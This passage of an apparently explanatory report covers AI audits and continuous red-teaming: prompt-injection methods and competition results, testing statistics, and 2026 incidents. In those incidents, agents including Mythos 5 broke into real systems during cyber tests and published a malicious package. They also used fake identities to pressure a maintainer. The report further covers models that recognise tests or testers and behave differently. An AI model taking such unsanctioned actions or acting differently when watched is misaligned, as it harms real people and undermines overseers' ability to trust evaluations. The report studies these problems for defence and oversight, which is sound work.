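Experiments suggest that the first kind of failure is a real danger. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, tested 12 models on 33 medical cases written by doctors and found that a clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of answers choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. An earlier study gave 23 models instructions that gently favoured a sponsored flight, and most recommended it although it cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisited that result and found that a short user request for a comparison table defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. These experiments show how models respond to commercial incentives, but not that OpenAI exposes its models to them.

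Measurements of the live product are more limited. For *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, the search-marketing firm SE Ranking entered 50,006 commercial queries and got ads on 26% of them. About one in seven of those ads were off-topic. In 96% of placements, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. That fits OpenAI's claim that ads are separate from answers, but a model can favour a company without citing it.

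Researchers are also starting to work from shared evidence. *CHO-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI models rank ads, draws on public libraries of ads that people have seen in ChatGPT. The DSA will require OpenAI to publish its own ad repository, which should make it easier to check whether the ads follow the rules.

### Engagement targets and companion features

Outsiders can see ads on the screen, but an engagement target is a number in an internal document, so they can only look for behaviour that it might encourage. Testers of a companion chatbot, which offers friendship or romance, could have many accounts say goodbye and record how often the chatbot tries to keep them talking. They would still not know whether the company intended this or had just trained the chatbot on conversations that users enjoyed.

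An auditor inside the company could ask whether the product team's goals include daily use or conversation length, and whether anyone is assigned to measure dependence. If a change makes people talk to a chatbot for 20% longer, the company's records should show whether anybody asked why. Longer conversations might mean the chatbot has become more useful, or lonely people are finding it harder to stop.

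Some companies now acknowledge this risk. Scott and Jahangir note that Google added users' unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its 2026 risk assessments under the DSA. But listing a risk does not show whether a product's targets make it worse.

Outside tests have tended to check safeguards instead. In October 2026 the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the chatbot failed in five key areas, and *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that guardrails OpenAI had promised were not working. These results help parents judge whether the product is safe today, but they do not show whether the cause was an engagement target, a rushed launch or a technical problem that OpenAI had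 failed to notice.

### Pay, shares and deadlines

To find the cause, an auditor would have to examine the company itself, starting with how it pays people. Records such as bonus formulas, promotion criteria and team goals let the auditor work out what a decision is worth to the person making it.

Suppose a manager will get a bonus of $100,000 for launching a product this quarter, and nothing for launching it later. The company will take the bonus back if a serious fault emerges within a year, and testers put the chance of that at 20%. Launching this quarter is still worth $80,000 to the manager on average. To cancel out this incentive, the company would have to add a penalty of $400,000 whenever a fault emerged, because 0.2 × $400,000 = $80,000. It would be easier to stop tying the bonus to the launch date.

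Shares can matter more than bonuses, so an auditor would want to know how much of a decision-maker's wealth depends on the company's value and when they can sell. Someone who can sell shares next month has a reason to delay bad news until after the sale. But owning shares does not always work against safety, because a person who must hold them for ten years has a reason to avoid a disaster.

The auditor could check for deadline pressure by listing recent releases and comparing the days planned for safety testing with the days testers actually got. Adding the dates of rivals' launches would help show the effect of competition. If testing shrank from ten days to four whenever a rival had just released a model, that would be a warning sign, though the company's models might have been minor updates that needed less testing. Interviews with the people who ran the tests could help settle this,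 because they will often know what they dropped and who asked them to hurry. But they may speak freely only if their managers cannot find out who said what.

Some current frameworks would allow this kind of investigation. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine a company's safety decision-making and give them its governance records. The proposals for internal audit cover who can approve or override a release, and Accenture's embedded evaluators at Anthropic are supposed to track deployment decisions. But people with access to decisions may still not examine the rewards behind them. CDT warns that badly designed outside assessment could miss the most consequential causes of risk, and pay and deadlines would be easy ones to leave out.

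The main published assessments have not tested these incentives directly. The DSA audits focus on platforms' legal duties, and Anthropic's yearly outside review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not what its staff stood to gain. METR's check on how Anthropic divides its computing power probably came closest, but the company dropped it midway.

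## How continuous red-teaming works

An auditor who knows what a company rewards can guess where its products will fail, and red-teamers attack the products to find out. Much of the recent published work on red-teaming concerns AI agents, which act for a user by doing things like reading email, browsing the web or running code. The attack that worries their developers most is prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent instructions that conflict with what its user or developer wants. The attacker can type the instructions into the chat (direct injection) or put them in something the agent will read while it works, such as an email or a web page (indirect injection).

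### One round, step by step

Suppose a company is about to launch an agent that reads a firm's email and pays its invoices. The red team starts by deciding which harms matter and who might cause them. The worst harm is probably a payment to a criminal, and the most likely attacker is someone who can email the firm but cannot see the agent's instructions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team does this. It recommends starting from the harm and working backwards to its possible causes, which makes the findings more likely to matter in practice. Microsoft's team also plays the part of well-meaning users, because a tired accountant with an ambiguous request could trigger a wrong payment too.

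The team then generates attempts. Human specialists are creative and know the field, but they are slow and expensive. Crowds bring more variety. Automated attackers, which are usually AI models, can write an attempt, check the result and try again thousands of times. Companies tend to combine these sources. For Google's office software, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists human red-teamers, automated attacks, reports from outside researchers, and attacks that others have made public.

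Someone has to judge whether each attempt worked. A simple program can check whether the invoice agent paid the wrong account, but not whether a chatbot responded badly to a user in distress. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI judges do well on simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields like medicine and cybersecurity, where the team turned to human experts.

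The team then reproduces the successful attacks, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by likelihood and damage. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts but loses £50,000 when it does costs an average of £50 per attempt, so it should rank well above one that works one time in ten but only misfiles an email.

At Microsoft, the red team only finds problems, and product teams fix them. A quick fix could be to make the agent ask a person to confirm any payment to a new account. Retraining a model takes longer, so Google uses simple rule changes against immediate threats while it retrains its filters and Gemini on variations of the new attack.

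Finally, the team should retest the agent using the original attack and variations that the developers did not use in training, with the new defence switched on and then off. It should check that the agent still pays genuine invoices, because an agent that refused every invoice would pass all the security tests. The team should also add old failures to a permanent set of tests, so that it notices if a later update brings them back, and then start looking for new ones.

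### When to start another round

A single test before release covers one version of a system at one moment. Continuous red-teaming adds tests at regular intervals and after important changes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as a security event and retesting after changes to the documents that a system can search.

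A new tool is another good reason to test again. If the invoice agent gains the ability to add new payees, a failure that used to be harmless might now lose money. New safeguards also need testing, since they can introduce faults. So do systems similar to one that has just had an incident. Sometimes red-teaming itself leads to another round. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company updated its Atlas browser agent in December 2025 because its automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections.

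Even a minor update can undo earlier progress, so test results for one version may not hold for the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to compare three Anthropic models on matched attacks. Robustness improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but most of the gain disappeared in Fable 5.1. The models also differed in which kinds of request they were weak against.

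### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
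| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

A red team that tries an attack 100 times will probably miss a weakness that works once in 1,000 attempts, but an attacker who tries 1,000 times will probably find it. If a defense makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. Such a defense is still useful because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, a defender can aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

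Real attempts are not independent, mainly because attackers learn from their failures. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, tested an AI attacker against one of the company's own models. Given the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it could see the result of each attempt before making the next than when it made separate attempts, especially when it had many queries. A formula based on the success rate of separate attempts will therefore underestimate a persistent attacker.

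Differences between targets have the opposite effect. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never works in the other nine. The average success rate is 0.1%, so the formula predicts that 1,000 attempts at each scenario would break about 63% of the scenarios. They would actually break only 10%, because the attack never works in the other nine.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in attacks on frontier models using 159 harmful requests. Each request followed the formula, but the average success rate rose much more slowly with more attempts because some requests had tiny chances of success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) represents these differences with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Under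 this assumption, the share of requests that have resisted all k attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), where α describes how many requests are very hard to break. If α is 0.5, each halving of that share takes four times as many attempts, whereas under the simple formula with p = 0.1% it takes only about 693 more.

A red team should report results separately for each scenario and for several different numbers of attempts, because a single average could describe either a system that is slightly weak everywhere or one with a single serious vulnerability.

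### What the public competitions found

In March and April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran one of the largest public tests of this kind with the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants attacked agents built on 22 models without knowing which model they were attacking. The attacks took place in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping or handling medical records. An AI judge assessed the results, human experts handled appeals, and prizes totaled $171,800.

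Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The headline success rate was higher, at 12.7%, because the organisers divided successes by user sessions, which could include several attempts. Participants got every model to show every type of forbidden behaviour, a 100% success rate by that measure. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, which suggests that testing only the chat window would have missed much of the danger.

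The organisers then replayed 4,700 successful attacks against 19 models. A single query was enough to produce between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten queries most models came close to 100%. Because these attacks had already succeeded, the result shows how easily people can reuse known attacks, not how well a beginner would do. More capable models were not consistently harder to break.

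*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up in late 2025 that tested only indirect injections. Participants usually also had to stop the agent from revealing to the user that anything had gone wrong. Across 41 scenarios, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

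The models, the scenarios and the definition of success all changed between the two competitions, so the similar overall rates do not show that models had stopped improving. In the second competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. However, they could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker often lacks. A few skilled participants also strongly influenced the results.

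Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and current models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it ran again in early 2026 and then in April, June, July and August. New scenarios stop developers from preparing for the last test, but they make progress harder to measure. Reusing a few secret scenarios in each round would help.

The pool of attackers also changes over time. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that at the time of the first contest in September 2024, clever participants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says models have become substantially more robust since then, but that fewer people now have the skills and the desire to attack them. A lower success rate could therefore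 partly reflect a decline in skilled, motivated attackers.

### What companies report about their own testing

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues say simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Some of the weaknesses had little to do with AI. One video application was vulnerable because it used an outdated piece of ordinary software, which a team that tested only the model would have missed. Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models until they could resist a wide range of attacks. The paper gives no success rates from before and after the repairs, so readers cannot tell how much each round helped.

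Google's tests show why attackers must be able to adapt. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks were more successful against the defences of Gemini 2.0 in 16 of 24 cases. Google responded by training Gemini 2.5 on attacks from continuous automated red-teaming. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a system that continuously attacks past, current and future versions of the model. Gavish says this kind of training has made attacks less successful without making Gemini less efficient, but gives no figures.

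OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, learned by playing against other AI models. GPT-Red earned a reward for making them fail, and they earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Requiring them to finish the task matters because a model rewarded only for resisting attacks might learn to do nothing. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red no reward for attacks that broke the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not control.

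OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that its attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of Gray Swan's competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers attacking the same model. In a more realistic test, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, including canceling another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Afterwards, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against the Sol version. Sol had trained against the same attacker, so the figure shows how well the training worked but may not predict how well a different attacker would do. Indirect injections succeeded much more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against the other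 two versions, Terra and Luna. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking Sol after about 18 indirect attempts, compared with nearly 1,400 direct ones.

### Whether repeated rounds lower attack success

Fixes usually hold when the retest resembles the original attack. *ARES* (2026) describes an automated system that finds weaknesses in a model and in its training rewards, then repairs them. In a second round of testing, the rate at which it found vulnerabilities fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The remaining failures often involved ambiguous requests, and fixing them would probably have made the model refuse too many harmless ones. OpenAI also reports that one class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 now succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

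Collecting more attacks does not guarantee a better defence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two automated attackers against the same small model. One found 7,132 successful attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three new attacks. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most effective new attack hijacked it in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

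That difference was 19 tasks to 11, out of only 40 that the researchers had chosen because they were easy to attack. But the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried. They suspect the attackers were rewording a few successful ideas thousands of times. Their system, *PIPETTE* (2026), gives the attacker an extra reward for finding a new kind of attack. Models trained with it were much harder to hijack, though attackers who kept adapting for about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

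Updates can also leave the underlying weakness in place. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that new attacks succeeded about 13 percentage points more often when they resembled one that had worked in the previous round. The advantage was about the same whether or not the researchers had updated the defending model between rounds. If the updates had fixed what made those attacks work, the advantage should have shrunk.

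*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how much it helps to fix a whole family of attacks at once. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks and each round of testing finds one at random. If each fix blocks only the attack testers found, it takes about 519 rounds on average to block them all, because later rounds mostly find old attacks again. If the attacks belong to ten equal families and each fix blocks a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds. In practice the work would never be finished, because attackers invent new methods and companies release new models. The comparison still gives companies a good reason to look for the cause of a failure before they patch it.

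A team should not declare a problem fixed just because the original attack has stopped working. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing ordinary software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one case the repair blocked the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found another way in. These rounds were not independent, and repairing code is different from retraining a model.

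There is much less evidence on how long improvements last. OpenAI's account covers about six months of increasingly strong automated attackers, and the company did most of the testing itself. Most of Fable 5's improvement was gone by the next minor release. Repeated rounds probably make known kinds of attack less successful, but the benefit may not survive a company's next update.

### Bug bounties, government testers and certificates

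People outside a company can also take a regular part in continuous red-teaming. In a bug bounty, the company pays them for reporting flaws. Google runs one for its AI products and invites some researchers to live events where they can attack features before release. In October 2026, Gray Swan launched a contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and released new scenarios each week until 2 November.

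The 2025 competition awarded prizes both for every success, which encourages people to reuse an attack that works, and for the first success against each target, which encourages them to explore. The sponsor decides which flaws qualify, so outsiders have little financial reason to look for harms it leaves out.

Companies can recruit outside specialists to test their models more closely. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes the choices involved, including who joins the team, how much access they get and what instructions they receive. The company can then turn the specialists' findings into automated tests and repeat them on later models. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes using models without their safeguards. Participants have to sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public may learn little from the tests that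 allow the most access to the model.

Government testers can compare attacks on different companies' models. After the late-2025 competition, each AI company received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, while the British and American government institutes received all of them. The institutes could therefore check whether an attack on one company's model also threatened the others. NIST, the US standards agency, calls these competitions a unique way to see how AI systems hold up under attack.

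Customers can ask AI companies for a certificate that involves repeated testing. AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents that combines attacks on the agent with a structured audit, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. It calls for retests every quarter, which is a big improvement on a certificate based on one old test. But a company could change its model the day after a retest, so customers should ask whether an update triggers a new one. They should also check which agent, tools and model versions the certificate covers. Documents alone can be enough to meet some of the requirements on safety and harm to society.

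### What a credible report discloses

Companies can also use red-teaming mostly for show. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, accept that it can be valuable but argue that treating it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A company that announces "thousands of hours of red-teaming" has not said what the testers were allowed to attack, how hard they tried or whether the company fixed what they found.

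A credible report would disclose at least:

- the exact version of the system, including its tools and safeguards
- which harms the team looked for, and which it left out
- who the attackers were, what access they had, how many attempts they made and whether they could adapt
- what counted as a success, who judged it, and whether the success rate is per attempt, per session or per scenario
- whether the model had trained against the same attacks or the same attacker
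- how often the system refused harmless requests or failed at ordinary tasks
- what the company fixed, how it retested the fixes and which problems remain

Small differences in method can change which model looks safest. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested models at Cisco with single messages and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently under the two methods. A company could publish only the more flattering ranking without lying, but its customers could then easily choose the wrong model.

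A company can do all of this without publishing instructions for attackers. Dziemian and colleagues released their test environments and overall results but published only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on an openly available model and on none of the closed ones.

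## What audits and red-teaming do not cover

Even a well-documented round of testing covers only a tiny part of what people will do with an AI system. Coverage is the share of relevant systems, uses, risks and time periods that an audit or test examines. Nobody can measure coverage as a whole, but testers can use statistics to calculate exactly how often a system might still fail after passing every test.

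### What a clean result proves

Suppose a company runs n tests of its chatbot and sees no failures. If the chatbot really fails with probability p each time, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n, an expression that also appears in the formula for repeated attacks. By the usual 95% standard, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results is the one that makes this chance 5%:

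(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures at that rate in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

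The real rate may be much lower, or even zero. Whether this upper limit is acceptable depends on the harm each failure causes. A company could tolerate 10,000 clumsy answers in ten million, but not 10,000 payments to criminals.

The rule holds only if the tests are independent and representative. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 300 questions, each reworded ten times. If the ten versions of a question always pass or fail together, the company has effectively run 300 tests, and the limit is 1% instead of 0.1%.

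Unrepresentative tests are worse, because running more of them does not help. Suppose all 3,000 tests are in English, but 10% of real use is in other languages, where the chatbot fails 5% of the time. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the supposed limit, which means 50,000 failures in ten million uses. If nobody has tested a share u of real use, the only safe upper limit is

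u + (1 − u) × 3/n

With u at 10%, this limit never falls below 10%, even after a billion tests in English.

Red-teamers deliberately test where failures seem most likely, so their tests are unrepresentative. A clean result from a skilled team can therefore be better evidence than the rule suggests, but there is no formula for how much better.

### The incidents that checks missed

Several incidents in 2026 show how much a company's tests can miss. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought its models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems. The models had been told to retrieve secret data from a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious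 software package that 15 systems installed. In another, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before compromising one company's application, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. In May, when METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risks from Opus 4.6, neither organisation knew about the break-in. That review was about automated research, so the incident might not have changed its conclusion. But an auditor at the lower assurance levels has little chance of finding something the company has not noticed.

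Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe. The result is fairly reassuring, although it depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of Claude.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this serious. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. When Anthropic checked its newer monitors against the incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated.

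The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

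The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

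The two cases also show how little an average failure rate can reveal. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000, or roughly one in 23,500. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 AISI runs, or 21%. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's total covers several models and many kinds of test. AISI's challenge was also unusually hard, and a mistake in some prompts led the agent to believe there was no permitted way to solve it.

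### Systems, updates and harms outside the scope

One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was for internal research only and was about as capable as Mythos 5. An auditor who examined only released products would have had no reason to test it. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack and released models have extra safeguards. That may be right, but an auditor can learn little from it about how the company's own staff use unreleased models, possibly with fewer safeguards.

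A newer model is not always safer than the one an auditor tested, as Fable 5.1's weaker resistance to attacks showed. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. By contrast, in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and for Claude Opus 5. An auditor who had tested only the older model could not have predicted either change.

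Even for a single version of a model, the wording of a test can affect the results more than the choice of model does. AISI's RealityTest benchmark checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. Among 17 text models, disclosure rates for direct questions ranged from 8% to 92%. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. The questions were written by people and reflect how real users ask, and AISI warns that a narrow set of synthetic questions would be misleading. RealityTest covers five languages, more than many tests do, but a good score would provide no direct evidence about how a model responds in other languages.

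Evaluators miss some harms because nobody agreed to look for them. AISI's July challenge measured how well agents could attack a simulated network. The instructions did not forbid deceiving people, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. A report limited to attack ability could have correctly stated how often each model solved the challenge without mentioning that agents used fake identities.

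### Tests that are too easy

Tests of dangerous abilities can also fail because the model does too well. If a model solves every task, its score shows the minimum it can do, but not how much more it could do. To find an upper limit, the tester needs tasks that are clearly beyond the model.

METR (2026) ran into this problem when it evaluated Mythos 5 before its release in June. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit quickly. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. It also made mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions, and chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research task. But METR could not establish an upper limit from these results and said it would need to develop more hard tasks.

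METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This judgment relied partly on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and METR said that greater confidence would require more time, tests and information. This approach is reasonable when the available tests are not enough, but the conclusion then depends on those trends continuing and on Anthropic's information being right.

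Testers can also underestimate a model by stopping it too soon. AISI found that letting an agent use more computing power changes its measured ability, and even how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. A determined attacker may pay for much longer runs than the auditor did.

### Models that recognise a test or a tester

The rule of three assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 uses when it recognises a test and once in 100 otherwise. It would have about a 74% chance of passing all of 3,000 recognisable tests, but would fail about 100,000 times in ten million real uses.

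Models can often tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal activity of 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The signs that a model was making this distinction grew predictably with its size. An agent can also work out who is testing it. AISI placed one in a sealed-off environment on the institute's own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

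Abdelnabi and Salem point out in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model that recognises a test may try to pass it, or may help with a harmful request more readily because nothing real seems to be at stake. An auditor who knows that a model recognised the test therefore does not know in which direction to correct the result.

In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, on whether models also respond to the identity of the person they are talking to. They created 280 user identities in four equal groups:

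- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI
- ordinary Americans, as a baseline

Researchers gave Claude each user's name, email address and occupation through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which normally shows the model a user's email address. Claude then did four kinds of task unrelated to the user's identity: predicting its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimating its chances of solving hard problems, grading answers, and responding to borderline harmful requests.

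On average the effects were small. With well-known AI people, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had predicted fell by 1.4 percentage points, and its confidence that it could solve a hard problem fell by 1.5 points. It graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10 and did not refuse more requests.

The effects were much larger for a few people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious with the linguist Emily Bender. Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 were less confident with her, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

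This is becoming harder to catch by reading a model's reasoning. The user's identity appeared in 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning traces but in less than 3% of those from the latest Claude and GPT models, although their behaviour still changed. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, however, the figure was 63%. Zhong and colleagues did not find the changes obviously harmful in the situations they tried. More worryingly, they point out that many safety tests use invented names and companies, so they could miss behaviour that appears only when a model identifies the person it is dealing with as important. An auditor could at least run the same test under several identities, including real ones, and compare the results.

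### Replaying the AISI incident

Test recognition also makes it harder to judge what went wrong in July. If Mythos 5 honestly believed that its targets were simulated, its behaviour would be less alarming, because it would not have meant to harm anyone.

To investigate this for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less markedly. In the original incident, an agent decided that the software platform GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but still treated the developers using it as part of the exercise, according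 to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Anthropic found much the same in its own incident. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic said its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

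These results weaken the excuse that a model behaved badly only because it took the situation for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. The advice seems sound, because a model that too readily treats the people it harms as imaginary could do the same outside a test.

It is harder to tell whether newer models have improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models attacked less because they were better trained or because they recognized the test. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped. Biased reasoning of this kind has declined across its released models, and more alignment training reduced it on a test that the training had not used.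 But in Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. These runs do not show what the models would do if they believed the targets were real.

### Sampling real use

Studying real use is one way around test recognition. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors cannot trust test environments alone and must sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling random interactions does not let anyone anticipate new problems.

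Randomly sampling real conversations would solve the problem of unrepresentative tests, and the rule of three would apply properly. But it is a poor way to find rare failures. If a chatbot fails once in every 100,000 conversations, a sample of 3,000 has only about a 3% chance of including a failure, although ten million conversations would include about 100. The auditor would also be reading people's private conversations, and any harm would already have happened.

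Steinhardt is right that auditors need constructed tests, because these can focus on rare and dangerous situations before a model is released. Chiodo's samples of real conversations would be most useful for checking those tests. If a model flatters people in 2% of test conversations and 10% of real ones, the auditor knows that the test underestimates how often the model flatters people.

### The cost of realism

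Testers can also make their tests more like real use, but this can cause actual harm. AISI gave its agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it, and that access let the agents reach real people.

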